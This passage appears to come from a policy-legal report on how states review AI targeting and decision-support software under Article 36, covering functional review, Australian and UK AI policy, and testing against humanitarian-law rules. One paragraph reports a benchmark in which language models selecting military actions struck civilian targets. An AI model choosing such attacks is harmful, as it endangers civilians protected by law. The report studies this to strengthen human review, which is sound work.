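The software may also change after the reviewer has set the conditions. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and describes how they continually modify, retrain and fine-tune models. In a University of Amsterdam interview (2026) about the thesis, she says that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the interface, data and models. She adds that updated systems "usually cannot be adequately tested" and that a small change to the code can have large consequences. A condition based on the version the reviewer saw may be too lenient for the version analysts are using six months later.

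Supporters of software review reasonably reply that every conditional approval depends on the people who receive it. When a reviewer forbids the use of a mortar near houses, armies rely on training and discipline to enforce the limit, and they could do the same for software. But a mortar crew can usually tell from a map that there are houses near the target. An analyst may see nothing wrong with a mistaken nomination, so the check has to be good enough to uncover errors that are not obvious.

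Developers can build some of the conditions into the software. They could disable nominations outside the area for which they have tested it, or prevent an analyst from approving a target before opening the underlying intelligence. The ICRC recommends interfaces that let users challenge an output and understand how the system produced it. Such measures are worth having, and a reviewer can verify that they work by examining the software, for example by confirming that the approval button stays locked until the analyst opens the file. But the reviewer would have to watch analysts work to learn whether they then read the file and whether they ever reject a nomination because of it.

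## The case for reviewing people and software together

A reviewer who watches analysts at work is assessing more than the software. On the broadest view of legal review, this is right, because a decision to attack depends on the tool, its users, their procedures and the time they have. So the same software could pass review in one unit and fail in another.

None of the main proposals sets out this view as a complete procedure. Damian Copeland, a colonel and legal officer in the Australian Army, comes closest with a step-by-step review of a system's functions, but he designed it for autonomous weapons. Other writers have applied his idea to military AI in general, analysed what makes decision support dangerous, or listed questions for reviewers to ask.

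### Reviewing functions one at a time

An ordinary weapons review mostly leaves aside the rules on attacks because, as Sanders and Copeland explain in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the reviewer presumes the person operating the weapon will obey the law. In their example, if a soldier fires a heavy machine gun, the reviewer does not ask whether the gun can tell civilians from combatants or spare an enemy who is out of the fight. If the same gun is part of a machine that defends itself autonomously, the reviewer has to examine those questions in detail, because no soldier will make those judgements when it fires.

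The functional review that Copeland describes in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024) builds on this point. When software takes over a task that the law of armed conflict regulates, the reviewer can no longer presume compliance and has to test for it. The functional step supplements the usual review. In outline, the reviewer does the following for each function:

1. Identify the legal rule that governs the function.
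2. Decide what standard of performance counts as compliance.
3. Describe the settings in which the system will perform the function, and obtain its technical and performance data.
4. Assess the legal risk in each setting, including risks from unreliable, unpredictable or unexplained behaviour.
5. Determine how much human control would make the function lawful, and confirm who is responsible.

The reviewer relies on tests in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. Sanders and Copeland suggest recording the results in a matrix with a line for each rule. They imagine a drone that can recognise a military target well enough from 300 metres in clear air, but from only 30 metres through smoke or cloud. The reviewer would restrict target recognition in smoke or cloud, but not the drone's other functions.

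The standard in the second step is partly a policy choice. Sanders and Copeland note that a state could hold a machine to a higher standard than the one the tribunal required in Galić, which was a reasonable belief that the target was lawful.

States have accepted some of this reasoning. According to another post in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series*, the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed in 2023 that reviews should consider a system's technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of targets. The Australian Defence Force added the functional step to its revised review guide and in March 2024 planned to test it over the next 12 to 24 months.

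Copeland's review is only partly a review of people and software together. It tests the software's functions and treats people mainly as a control on it, without testing how well they do their own jobs. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021) applies similar reasoning to any AI system used "in relation to targeting", a phrase broad enough to include tools that only advise.

### Applying the method to a targeting tool

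For decision support, the reviewer also has to list the human functions. For example, a tool might find possible targets in drone footage, rank them and match each one to a munition. Analysts then check its nominations, and a commander decides whether to attack.

| Function | Who performs it | Governing rule | What the reviewer would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find possible targets | Software | Distinction | How often it marks civilian vehicles and buildings as military in each setting |
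| Verify each target | Analysts | Precautions, in support of distinction | How many planted errors they catch at their normal workload |
| Rank the targets | Software | Precautions: where several targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one likely to endanger civilians least | Whether the ranking takes danger to civilians into account |
| Match munitions to targets | Software | Precautions in the choice of weapon | Whether it offers less destructive options |
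| Weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Commander | Proportionality | Whether the commander gets an estimate of the harm in time to question it |
| Cancel the attack if circumstances change | Commander or attacking crew | Precautions | Whether news of civilians reaches them before they fire |

The ranking function is easy to overlook because it resembles ordinary office administration. But if the software ranks targets only by military value, it does not help the commander choose between two similar targets by picking the one that puts civilians at less risk, and the commander may assume that the ranking already accounts for that risk.

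The functions also affect one another. Suppose the tool marks 100 vehicles as military, five of which are civilian, and the analysts have time to check only the 20 it ranks highest. If it ranks buses highly because they carry many people, three of the five errors might be among those 20. Testing the target-finding function alone would give an error rate of 5 per cent, but 15 per cent of the vehicles the analysts check would be civilian. The reviewer would discover this only by running the functions in sequence.

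The analysts' mistakes may also resemble the software's. Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argues in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025) that people and decision-support tools shape each other. She discusses software that identifies threats by how people move. It may misidentify a disabled civilian whose gait was not in the training data, and an analyst with the same idea of what a threat looks like will probably not notice the error. A unit that catches nine out of ten random errors in an exercise might catch far fewer of this kind. Copeland's method can account for this problem only if the reviewer tests analysts on errors that look convincing.

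### Deciding which tools to review

In another contribution to the Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2025 Series* (2025), Netta Goussac of SIPRI and Rain Liivoja of the University of Queensland extend the functional approach to military AI generally. They give four reasons why AI needs an adapted review:

- Armed forces use it for many purposes, some of them quite unlike a weapon, so more areas of law apply.
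- Its performance can be unreliable and difficult to evaluate.
- Developers keep changing it, so acquiring it is more like buying a service than buying goods.
- Companies often hold the technical expertise and the performance data.

Goussac and Liivoja warn that reviews would be less useful under an "overly narrow or legalistic approach" that puts too much effort into deciding whether a tool is "new", or whether it counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. They suggest that a state look at what the tool does, ask whether international law regulates any of those functions, and check that it can comply. Gospel nominates targets, and the rule of distinction governs the choice of targets, so this approach would require a review of Gospel whatever its label.

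Taken literally, this threshold is very low. Payroll software, for example, performs a regulated function because it handles personal data, which human rights law protects. States would still need a filter such as Klonowska's four criteria to decide which tools deserve more than a brief look. The wording of Article 36 still sets the minimum for a state that wants to do only what the treaty requires. Goussac and Liivoja advise on how to make reviews effective, and do not claim that the law obliges states to adopt a functional threshold.

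They are firmer about what should follow from a review. A finding that the tool's normal or expected use would be unlawful should override any advice to use it. If the reviewer finds the use lawful, decision-makers can still reject the tool on technical, ethical or other grounds.

The post previews *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, a larger work by Goussac, Liivoja, Copeland and three colleagues that was still forthcoming in August 2025. The post includes targeting among the military uses of AI but does not offer a separate procedure for tools that only advise. Its most practical recommendation is that states speeding up procurement should plan where legal reviews will fit.

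Five of the six also wrote *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders and colleagues, 2024), the report of a meeting that the Australian Defence Force convened in Sydney in April 2024. Experts from eight states took part. At a further meeting in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries review AI-enabled capabilities as well as autonomous weapons (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The titles of both reports mention only autonomous weapons, which shows that these still get most of the attention.

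### The setting in which people use the software

A tool can perform the same function safely in one headquarters and dangerously in another. Blanchard and Bruun attribute these differences to three sets of factors, which they apply to both autonomous weapons and decision support.

Operating conditions are the properties of the environment, such as how well the force knows it in advance, how cluttered it is and how quickly it changes. System affordances are what the hardware, software and connections allow a tool to do. In some experimental programmes, for example, developers have connected decision-support tools to fire-control systems so that the AI can cue a weapon automatically. Control architectures determine who can authorise the use of a system, under what conditions and with how much automation. They can also include procedures for verifying outputs and deciding how much weight to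 give them in an intelligence assessment.

A legal review could reach a different result when the software's setting, connections to other systems, or approval process changes, even if its code stays the same. If a unit moves a tool that identifies vehicles in drone footage from open desert to a market town, the tool has many more civilian vehicles to misidentify. If engineers connect it to a fire-control system, people have less time to notice a mistake. If a commander lets one analyst approve targets that previously needed two, one fewer person checks for mistakes.

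Blanchard and Bruun also point out that harm can result from a design choice rather than a malfunction or human error. Designers intend these tools to filter out the complexity and noise of the battlefield. A tool that shows vehicles but not pedestrians may be completely accurate about the vehicles and still give a poor impression of how many people are nearby.

These factors are useful headings for a reviewer, but Blanchard and Bruun offer them to policymakers as ways to reduce harm, not as steps in a legal review. They consider it unsettled how far Article 36 applies to decision support.

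### The fit between people and equipment

A sociotechnical system is one in which people, technology and institutions work together towards a goal. In the Lieber Institute's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), Mitt Regan, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, makes the general case for looking at the whole process, and his best example is much older than modern AI.

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's equipment correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian signal. Key members of the crew reported that it was descending and transmitting a military signal, and the captain authorised two missiles. Official investigators blamed human error under stress, since the ship was also fighting Iranian speedboats.

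Later research identified the display's design as a contributing cause. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not how fast it was changing, so the crew had to compare readings from different times and calculate the rate in their heads or by hand. A systems engineer had suggested displaying the rate of change, but the final design did not include it.

A test of the equipment's accuracy would have found nothing wrong with the altitude readings, but an exercise with a crew under pressure might well have exposed the problem. The missing rate of change cannot explain why the crew also misreported the civilian signal. Still, the example is good evidence that accurate equipment can make a fatal mistake more likely.

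Regan also concludes that people in different jobs need different explanations of the same system. A reviewer should therefore accept a tool as "explainable" only if the analyst and the commander, as well as its engineers, understand it well enough to do their own work.

The other lesson concerns responsibility, which Regan would distribute among the many people who influence a decision. Supporters of reviewing only weapons are likely to object, because their best argument is that one identifiable person answers for each attack. Shared responsibility is compatible with that argument if the commander remains responsible for the attack, while designers and senior staff answer for the conditions in which the commander decides. But when many people share responsibility, each can blame the others, so Copeland's requirement to confirm who is responsible for each function is worth keeping.

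Regan's account helps to locate risks, but it contains no test for deciding whether a force may lawfully use a system.

### Questions and evidence for a combined review

Zena Assaad, an engineering lecturer, and Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer, connect the wider process to Article 36 in their paper for Perry World House. Their framework has three layers: the system's lifecycle, the targeting cycle and legal review.

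In the lifecycle layer, planners identify the legal obligations at the start, designers make the system explainable and auditable, and developers test whether it is technically sound and complies with the law. At deployment, the force trains operators in both the technology and their legal accountability. In the targeting layer, people keep the authority to question or override the tool, from developing a target to assessing the results of a strike. The third layer is legal review, which Assaad and Dorsey think may have to be continuous or repeated.

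Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, which is partly why they want checks that go beyond it. This may concede too much, because a reviewer who followed the ICRC's guide would have to consider how the force expected its analysts to use Gospel, including how quickly they were to approve the targets it nominated, and could refuse approval on that basis. Their framework shows where legal checks should take place, but not how to adapt the review itself.

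Dustin Lewis of Harvard Law School offers more specific questions in a 2019 post on an ICRC blog. He lists 16 matters that a reviewer might assess, which fall roughly into three groups:

- Six concern human responsibility. People should keep their legal agency, the intent and knowledge on which legal responsibility depends, and all value judgements under the law of armed conflict. It should also be possible to attribute the system's use to a state and to individuals, to explain it, and to reconstruct it afterwards.
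- Five concern the model. The reviewer looks at how it represents the world, its biases, the dependencies between its components, and whether it uses proxies for legally relevant characteristics. The reviewer also checks for "normative inversion", in which software assumes that anyone may be attacked and so reverses the presumption that people are civilians.
- Five concern operation. They are continuing monitoring, thresholds for switching the system off or reviewing it again, a way to prevent its use after a critical safety feature has degraded, limits on improvisation, and maintenance that anticipates failures.

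The question about proxies is worth asking about Lavender, which reportedly considers changes of residence when it scores people. In a war that forces civilians from their homes, a change of address is weak evidence that someone belongs to an armed group. Lewis takes no position on whether the law requires reviewers to assess everything on his list.

A reviewer who combined these proposals would need evidence from many parts of the armed forces and from their suppliers:

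| What the reviewer examines | Evidence needed | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| How well the software performs each regulated function | Test results for each setting, broken down by type of error | The developer and military test staff |
| What the software treats as signs of a target | Input features, score thresholds and known biases | The developer and intelligence staff |
| Operating conditions | Planned areas of use, expected civilian presence and comparison with test settings | Operational planners |
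| System affordances | Connections to weapons and other systems, and the settings that users can change | Engineers and the unit's technical staff |
| Control architectures | Approval rules, staffing plans and permitted levels of automation | Operational headquarters and the unit's commander |
| How people use the output | Exercises at realistic speed, workloads and rates of rejected nominations | The unit and its trainers |
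| Interface and explanations | User trials, and design requests that the developer rejected | The developer and users |
| Whether people can reconstruct and stop the process | Logs, shutdown thresholds and the names of those with authority to act | The developer, the unit and its headquarters |

Companies may be reluctant to provide their share of the evidence. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent states from obtaining information from industry. A defence ministry therefore has to secure access when it negotiates the purchase, since it will have much less leverage afterwards. Evidence about users is also difficult to get, because there may be no unit using the tool at the time of purchase. The reviewer would then have to rely on trials with stand-in users or postpone part of the approval.

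### Approving a process that keeps changing

Critics can object that a process of this kind has no fixed form to approve. Analysts move to other jobs, commanders rewrite procedures and engineers update the software, and any of these changes may happen before the review is finished.

Some writers who favour a wider view make the difficulty clearer. Greipl describes control over a tool as distributed and changing throughout its lifecycle. Regan warns that operators may come to rely informally on AI for unintended uses. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Maven, which began as a video-analysis tool and became a targeting tool after its operators experimented with it.

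Practitioners are also concerned about this problem. On 15 April 2026 the ICRC brought legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts together in Kyiv to examine how decentralised innovation and AI decision-support tools may affect legal reviews. *Legal Review of Weapons in the Context of Decentralized Development, Acquisition, Deployment*, from Harvard's programme on armed conflict (HLS PILAC), describes the meeting.

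One solution is to approve a specification instead of a particular group of people. Aviation regulators similarly certify an aircraft for a minimum crew, and any suitably qualified pilots can then fly it. The specification for the drone-footage tool could require five trained analysts on each shift, limit nominations to the number they can check, and list the permitted areas and connections. It could also require each unit to pass an exercise before using the tool. Analysts could then come and go without affecting the approval. If a shift had only three analysts, the approval would not cover it unless the unit reduced nominations.

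A specification of this kind fits Article 36 reasonably well for states that regard the use of targeting software as a method of warfare. It describes a standing practice and leaves the tactics of each operation to commanders. But none of the proposals establishes that Article 36 requires states to approve staffing levels or exercise results. A ministry that approved them would be acting on policy or on its own interpretation of what a competent review involves.

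The reviewer would also need a rule for deciding which changes matter. Buchan would require states to review AI again only after a material change, not continuously. A state that modified its network-defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks would have to review it again, but a state that made a drone lighter to save fuel would not. The same distinction could apply to people, although Buchan does not discuss staffing. Replacing one trained analyst with another would not be material, but abolishing the second analyst's check would be.

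Someone also has to notice the changes. Copeland proposes a "governance stage" in which the state monitors a system's legality while forces are using it. Sanders and Copeland suggest that lawyers in the field could assess small operational changes, while central government handles larger ones such as the introduction of machine learning. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or be able to reach experts who have it. His doubt is justified when engineers have retrained a model, but it matters less when a lawyer is checking whether a unit still meets its specification, since some of those checks, such as counting the analysts on a shift, require no knowledge of neural networks.

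Setting the figures is harder. Article 36 sets no minimum proportion of planted errors that analysts must catch, and a reviewer who demanded 90 per cent would have to justify that number. One unit's result also may not apply to another. Rested analysts who know they are in an exercise may perform much better than tired ones six weeks into a war. A ministry could require units to repeat the exercise at intervals, under conditions closer to combat, but a unit that failed during a war would have to stop using the tool when its commanders probably wanted it most.

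## How defence ministries divide the work between legal review and AI policy

A defence ministry can regulate training, human control and responsibility for AI through an AI policy, without needing a legal review. Published documents from Australia and the United Kingdom imply that in both ministries a lawyer decides whether forces can use a capability lawfully, while departmental policy governs how staff develop it, control it and answer for the results. This division is partly an inference, because neither ministry presents it as a theory of legal review and the documents come from different offices and years.

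### Australia's rules on legal review

Australia's reviewers work from the revised internal guide that Copeland described in his 2024 Lieber Institute post. Part I defines terms and allocates responsibilities. Part II sets out the ordinary review for legal officers, and Part III adds the functional step for new technology.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020), in force until July 2023, covered the study, development, acquisition and adoption of new or materially modified weapons, means and methods of warfare. The version the department released is heavily redacted, but it shows that staff had to consult Defence's lawyers at every formal decision point and could not bring an item into service without a legal review. The Australian Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues* summarises much the same account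 of the department's practice, which the department later gave to a parliamentary inquiry. The department added that it uses a "system of controls", made up of layers of governance, policies and procedures, to manage the risks of using any technology, including AI.

### Australia's AI policy

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) provides some of those layers. It covers AI for both office work and combat, from research to decommissioning.

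One identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is accountable for a capability at each stage of its life. When the capability moves to another stage, for example from acquisition into service, a new officer takes over and staff must document the transfer. Before handing over, the outgoing officer must record the AI's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor.

The Accountable Officer is also responsible for applying a suitable "control model", which describes how users and the AI interact and how people keep control while the AI operates. The department's examples range from direct human supervision to machines working with other machines. The officer must ensure that users have training and support in proportion to the risk. For a targeting tool, the control model can matter as much as the software's error rate, because it determines whether and how an analyst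 checks each nomination.

### Whether an Australian targeting tool would receive a review

Article 36 appears in the AI policy only under the heading "AI in weapon systems". There the department repeats that Australia must review all new weapons, means and methods of warfare, but its instruction to staff is narrower. They must seek legal advice as early as possible when they study, develop, acquire or adopt "AI in a weapon system", so that lawyers can determine whether and when a review is necessary.

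Suppose an official is buying software that ranks suspected fighters for analysts to investigate. The instruction does not clearly apply, because the software is not in a weapon system. The official still has a general duty to consider any legal obligations that the AI may raise. A careful official would therefore ask a lawyer, but others could conclude from the heading that Article 36 concerns only people who buy weapons such as missiles and armed drones.

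A review seems likely if the question does reach a lawyer. The guide's full title covers weapons, means and methods, as did the 2020 instruction. In its national position on the online Cyber Policy Portal, Australia also accepts that a cyber capability can "in certain circumstances" be a weapon, means or method that requires a review. But the AI policy has no rule on software that only recommends targets, and the guide's definitions, which would probably decide the matter, are internal.

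The gap is therefore mainly in which tools staff refer to lawyers. The department could close most of it by telling staff to seek legal advice on AI "used in targeting" as well as AI in a weapon system. Lawyers could still decide that a particular tool needed no review.

Another gap concerns intelligence. The policy covers the armed forces, the department and two of its intelligence organisations, but the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects electronic intelligence, applies its own AI ethics framework. If the directorate built a model that scored people by their phone records and the armed forces acted on the scores, officials under two different policies would each be responsible for part of the process.

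The parliamentary inquiry did not examine AI decision support closely, because most of its evidence concerned lethal autonomous weapons. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the inquiry that Article 36 reviews lack transparency and accountability, since nobody can compel a state to conduct one and states need not disclose the results. Researchers at the University of Queensland called Defence's AI policy "confused and convoluted" and asked who was responsible for it. The subcommittee concluded that existing law, including Article 36, was adequate, and treated automation bias as something for Defence to reduce through design and training. The later AI policy divides the work in roughly the same way.

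### The United Kingdom's review practice

British documents are clearer about what needs legal review. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, an account of its practice from around 2016, lists "software used for processing target data" among the items that require review, along with sights, laser designators and data links. A program that nominates targets processes target data, so it needs a review even if a person decides on every attack.

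The ministry gives navigation equipment and a new tactical radio as examples of items that may not need a legal review, which is close to Buchan's threshold for review. When its lawyers decide against a review, they record the decision in a document called a "non-review". They also consider whether the new item changes the performance of other equipment enough to require a fresh review of that equipment.

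At the time, the reviewers were three military lawyers, one each from the navy, army and air force, at a doctrine centre outside the services' chains of command. They advised when the ministry committed money to developing a capability, when it committed fully to buying a particular product, and when the product entered service. For urgent purchases they could give advice orally and write it up later. The lead reviewer studied trial results and other technical evidence, asked the procurement team to correct any technical misunderstandings, and obtained a second lawyer's signature. Reviews could record limits on use. The account contains no method for assessing the people who would use the equipment.

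### The United Kingdom's AI policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), sets out rules about those people. It expressly covers decision-support tools, such as those that develop courses of action or allocate tasks within a force.

The directive requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every AI project receives an ethical risk rating, which determines who can approve it. Critical-risk projects need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, from ministers, while the organisation itself can approve minor-risk projects. When a tool moves from development into operational use, the receiving organisation's senior officer must understand and accept the risk.

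Project teams must also take legal advice at the start and at any relevant later stage. This requirement is broader than the Australian instruction because it applies to all AI projects within the directive's scope. The published text never mentions Article 36. It mentions legal reviews once, where it requires teams to analyse which functions people and AI will perform, partly to provide evidence for those reviews. The ministry removed references to internal policies from the public version, so the absence of Article 36 does not mean staff may skip a review.

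The directive uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice. Some of the safeguards most relevant to targeting are only recommended. For example, an expert "should" check the AI's output when it supports an important or risky decision, and the team "should" identify alternative sources of information when the AI advises an operator. A legal reviewer who thought a tool would be unlawful without these safeguards could make them a condition of approval, but under the AI policy alone, staff could omit them.

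### A British test case

The British armed forces are developing a "digital targeting web" that falls under both sets of rules. It will connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes it as a decision support system for human operators. The government has announced £1 billion for it and plans to deliver the first elements in 2026.

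In one of POST's hypothetical examples, a ground radar detects a suspected enemy tank. The system alerts a commander to a nearby reconnaissance drone, the drone confirms the tank's position, and the system matches the target to the best weapon in the area. Both the matching software and the data links would require legal review under the ministry's 2016 account. JSP 936 would apply to the AI.

It is less clear what the review would cover. The ministry's procedure follows a piece of equipment through its purchase, but the web will be a series of connected, continuously developed systems from several suppliers. A lawyer could approve the radar software and the drone's image software separately.

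Suppose each program mistakes 1 in 20 bulldozers for tanks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 1 bulldozer in 400. But if the same features confuse both programs, both could be wrong about nearly 1 in 20, and the drone's confirmation would be almost worthless. Neither file would show whether the programs' errors are independent.

The ministry has rules that could catch the problem. JSP 936 requires project teams to consider failures that spread between systems. The legal reviewers also check how a new item affects other equipment, which could lead them to reopen the radar file, but this depends on the engineers' analysis reaching them.

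### Norway, Canada and the United States

Documents from other states cover less of this subject. Norway's rule on operational planning systems, which SIPRI recorded in 2017, is the closest to the British position. According to *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a web page by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, Canada said in 2022 that the duty to review covers some cyber capabilities but not all. That position does not settle how Canada would treat a program that advises on air strikes. US policy leaves most advisory software outside weapons reviews.

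Shared standards are more likely to develop in AI policy than in legal review. When the UK issued JSP 936, a NATO board was working on a certification standard for responsible AI. Certification could save allies from repeating technical checks, but it could not replace their legal reviews. The UK, for example, conducts its own legal review even when an ally has already reviewed the equipment.

### What the Sydney meetings said about other processes

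Government experts discussed how legal review fits with other processes at two meetings in Sydney, both mostly about autonomous weapons. Before the March 2023 meeting, researchers collected a decade of states' submissions to the United Nations talks on those weapons. Sanders and Cavdarski report in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) that states' positions on legal review barely developed over that decade. One of the six themes in the submissions was how reviews relate to other regulatory mechanisms.

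The participants expanded the researchers' 18 discussion points into a list of 30 possible good practices. They also said that a key challenge is deciding where legal review ends and lawyers' advice during operations begins, because an autonomous weapon or its surroundings may change after deployment. Targeting tools could make this even harder to decide, since staff may use a tool for weeks before anyone plans a particular attack.

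Wolf, Sanders and colleagues report that "legal reviews in the context of other processes" was a theme of the April 2024 meeting. Participants also discussed how review as a process differs from review as an outcome, and the need to involve several disciplines. Some national presentations also covered AI-enabled capabilities in general.

Goussac and Liivoja, who helped to write the 2024 report, explain in a 2025 Lieber Institute post that states which conduct reviews generally see them as one part of designing and acquiring a capability. Decision-makers receive the legal advice alongside technical, operational, strategic and ethical advice. Some states have created new policy frameworks because they need to combine all this advice when a capability uses AI.

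### The case for dividing the work

The best reason to keep legal review separate is to prevent the legal finding from being weighed against other goals. Under JSP 936, ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with military effectiveness. An unlawful use cannot be traded off in this way, which is why Goussac and Liivoja want a finding of illegality to override all other advice. If the same committee scored legality, user training and cost on one risk scale, a serious legal problem could be treated as just one bad score among several good ones.

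The division also assigns tasks to people with the relevant expertise. A military lawyer can interpret the rule on precautions but may not know whether a screen layout will mislead a tired analyst. JSP 936 gives that work to human factors specialists, through a process that the UK Ministry of Defence already used for other equipment. The ministry has also had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021 to scrutinise and challenge its approach, according to its paper *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A small legal team could not easily reproduce this combination of specialist work and outside scrutiny.

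Ministries can also update policy faster than law, because they don't have to reopen a treaty or settle the meaning of "means of warfare" to do so. The UK plans to review JSP 936 at least every two years and is testing its more detailed guidance on live projects. Australia expects to adjust its controls as AI changes.

AI policy also applies to more systems than legal review does. If Australian lawyers decided that the software for ranking suspects fell outside Article 36, it would still need an Accountable Officer, a control model and trained users. If a ministry relied on legal review alone, the same decision could leave the software without comparable checks.

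### Whether anyone judges the combined process

The main objection to dividing the work is that each office may do its own job properly while nobody decides whether the combined process is lawful. Suppose an Australian reviewer approves the ranking software on condition that an analyst confirms every target. The reviewer means that the analyst should look for independent evidence. The Accountable Officer then chooses a control model in which the analyst reads a summary written by the software and presses a button marked "confirm". Users train on that screen, and the officer documents the handover. Everyone can reasonably say they followed the rules, even though the analyst checked the software's ranking only against the software's own summary.

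Australia's AI policy doesn't require the Accountable Officer to show the legal reviewer the control model, or to include in the handover documents any "employment considerations" the reviewer attached to the approval. The officer does have to pass on the tool's controls, and a conscientious one would include the legal conditions. The internal guide may contain a stricter rule. The functional step in the guide's Part III could help, since in Copeland's version the reviewer determines how much human control would make a function lawful. But then the reviewer and the Accountable Officer would both have a say over human control, and the AI policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement. The sensible solution would be for the reviewer to set the legal minimum and the Accountable Officer to decide whether to require more.

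Units may also have to work out the details themselves. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers five draft procedures for units that use algorithmic targeting, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. Units that write such procedures could end up deciding what "confirm" means in practice, long after the reviewer has signed the approval.

The UK connects its two processes better. Under JSP 936, staff must tell the relevant people about any controls that keep the use of AI lawful, and the analysis of human and machine functions is supposed to inform legal reviews. In the example, that analysis should show the reviewer that the analyst sees only the software's summary.

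However, the directive also allows teams to depart from requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the additional risk. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" in many respects. This flexibility is reasonable for an AI policy, but it is a problem if a legal approval assumed full compliance. A team might drop a planned check because it had too few experts, record the extra risk and obtain the required signature. The team would have to take further legal advice if this happened at a stage that counted as "relevant", but the directive does not explicitly require teams to refer a dropped safeguard back to the lawyer who relied on it.

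Sanders, who gave evidence to the Australian inquiry in a private capacity, argued that every capability "nested" in the targeting cycle needs independent assurance before forces rely on it. That would catch a poor ranking model or an unreliable data link, but it might miss the misunderstanding over "confirm", because the software, the training and the approval could each pass their own check. One official would need the authority to examine all three together and a duty to ask whether the result is lawful. The legal reviewer is the obvious candidate, but would need evidence from the engineers, trainers and commanders whose work the AI policies govern.

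## Testing the combined system against legal criteria

An official who had to judge the software, the training and the approval together would need evidence of how they perform together. Tests could supply much of it, but people disagree about whether a legal rule can become a test criterion and whether users have to take part in the tests. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025), Singh and Szajnfarber observe that testing has concentrated on the technical product and neglected how operators work with it, which may affect its performance.

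The rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality need different tests, and a tester can measure much more of the first than of the last.

### Distinction

A tester can show the tool people and objects of known status and count its wrong nominations. The count is most useful with separate totals for each category that the law protects, such as medical staff, homes, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Marta Bo, an international lawyer at the Asser Institute, writes in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that many states accept that it is still difficult to train a system to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer taking part in the fighting.

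A single overall rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose a test includes 900 people who are not lawful targets, 50 of them ambulance crew, and the tool nominates 45 of the 900, or 5 per cent. If 20 of those 45 are ambulance crew, the tool has nominated 40 per cent of the crew and about 3 per cent of everyone else, perhaps because it has learned to nominate anyone who drives quickly towards an explosion. A reviewer who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to investigate this difference.

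The test should also include files with too little evidence to establish anyone's status, because the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. The combined system handles such a file correctly if it makes no nomination or if the analyst sends the file back.

One published benchmark scores software in roughly this way. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises across three regions, in which general-purpose language models chose military actions over several turns. The measures included how often a model selected civilian targets and how often it selected "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces. All three models attacked civilian objects. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Google's Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90.

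Newer models have replaced all three, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models also acted alone, with nobody to reject their choices. The benchmark is still useful to a reviewer because it shows that two products built for the same general purpose can differ almost fourfold on a legally relevant measure. A ministry's choice between them therefore affects its level of legal risk.

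### Precautions

The duty to take precautions is mostly about what people do with information, so a test of compliance has to include those people. The tester can plant evidence that an attack should not go ahead and track what happens to that evidence.

Suppose a tester adds a recent report to each of 100 target files, saying that the suspect has sold the house and a family has moved in. The software displays 90 of the reports. Analysts open 63 of those, and in 50 cases they withdraw the nomination or ask for more intelligence, so half the warnings have no effect. If the software displayed all 100 reports and the analysts behaved as before, about 56 warnings would have an effect. If the software stayed the same but the analysts opened every report it displayed, about 71 would. Testing the software alone would have shown only that it displayed 90 of the 100 reports, and might have led the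 ministry to spend its money on the display.

Testing the last part of the duty, cancelling an attack when circumstances change, requires a timed exercise. The tester introduces news of civilians at a set moment and records whether it reaches the commander or crew before they fire.

The law requires only feasible precautions, and a test can also help the reviewer judge feasibility. The tester can run the same files at the planned pace and again with twice as much time per file. If the analysts catch many more warnings with the extra time, and the unit could have worked at that slower pace, the reviewer has evidence that the planned procedure omits a feasible precaution. If the extra time makes no difference, the reviewer should look elsewhere, perhaps at the analysts' access to other sources.

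### Proportionality

For proportionality, a tester can at least partly check the expected civilian harm by comparing a tool's estimates of how many civilians are present with the true numbers. The true numbers could come from exercises with role players, or from past strikes where investigators later established who was there.

Averages can also hide errors for individual buildings. Suppose a tool estimates that six people are in each of two buildings at night, but one is an empty office and the other is a block of flats with 12 residents. The average is right, but a commander who attacks the flats expects half as many people as are there. The tester therefore needs the size and direction of the error for each building, and the time of day. If the tool gives a range meant to contain the true number nine times in ten, the tester can check how often it does across 100 or so buildings.

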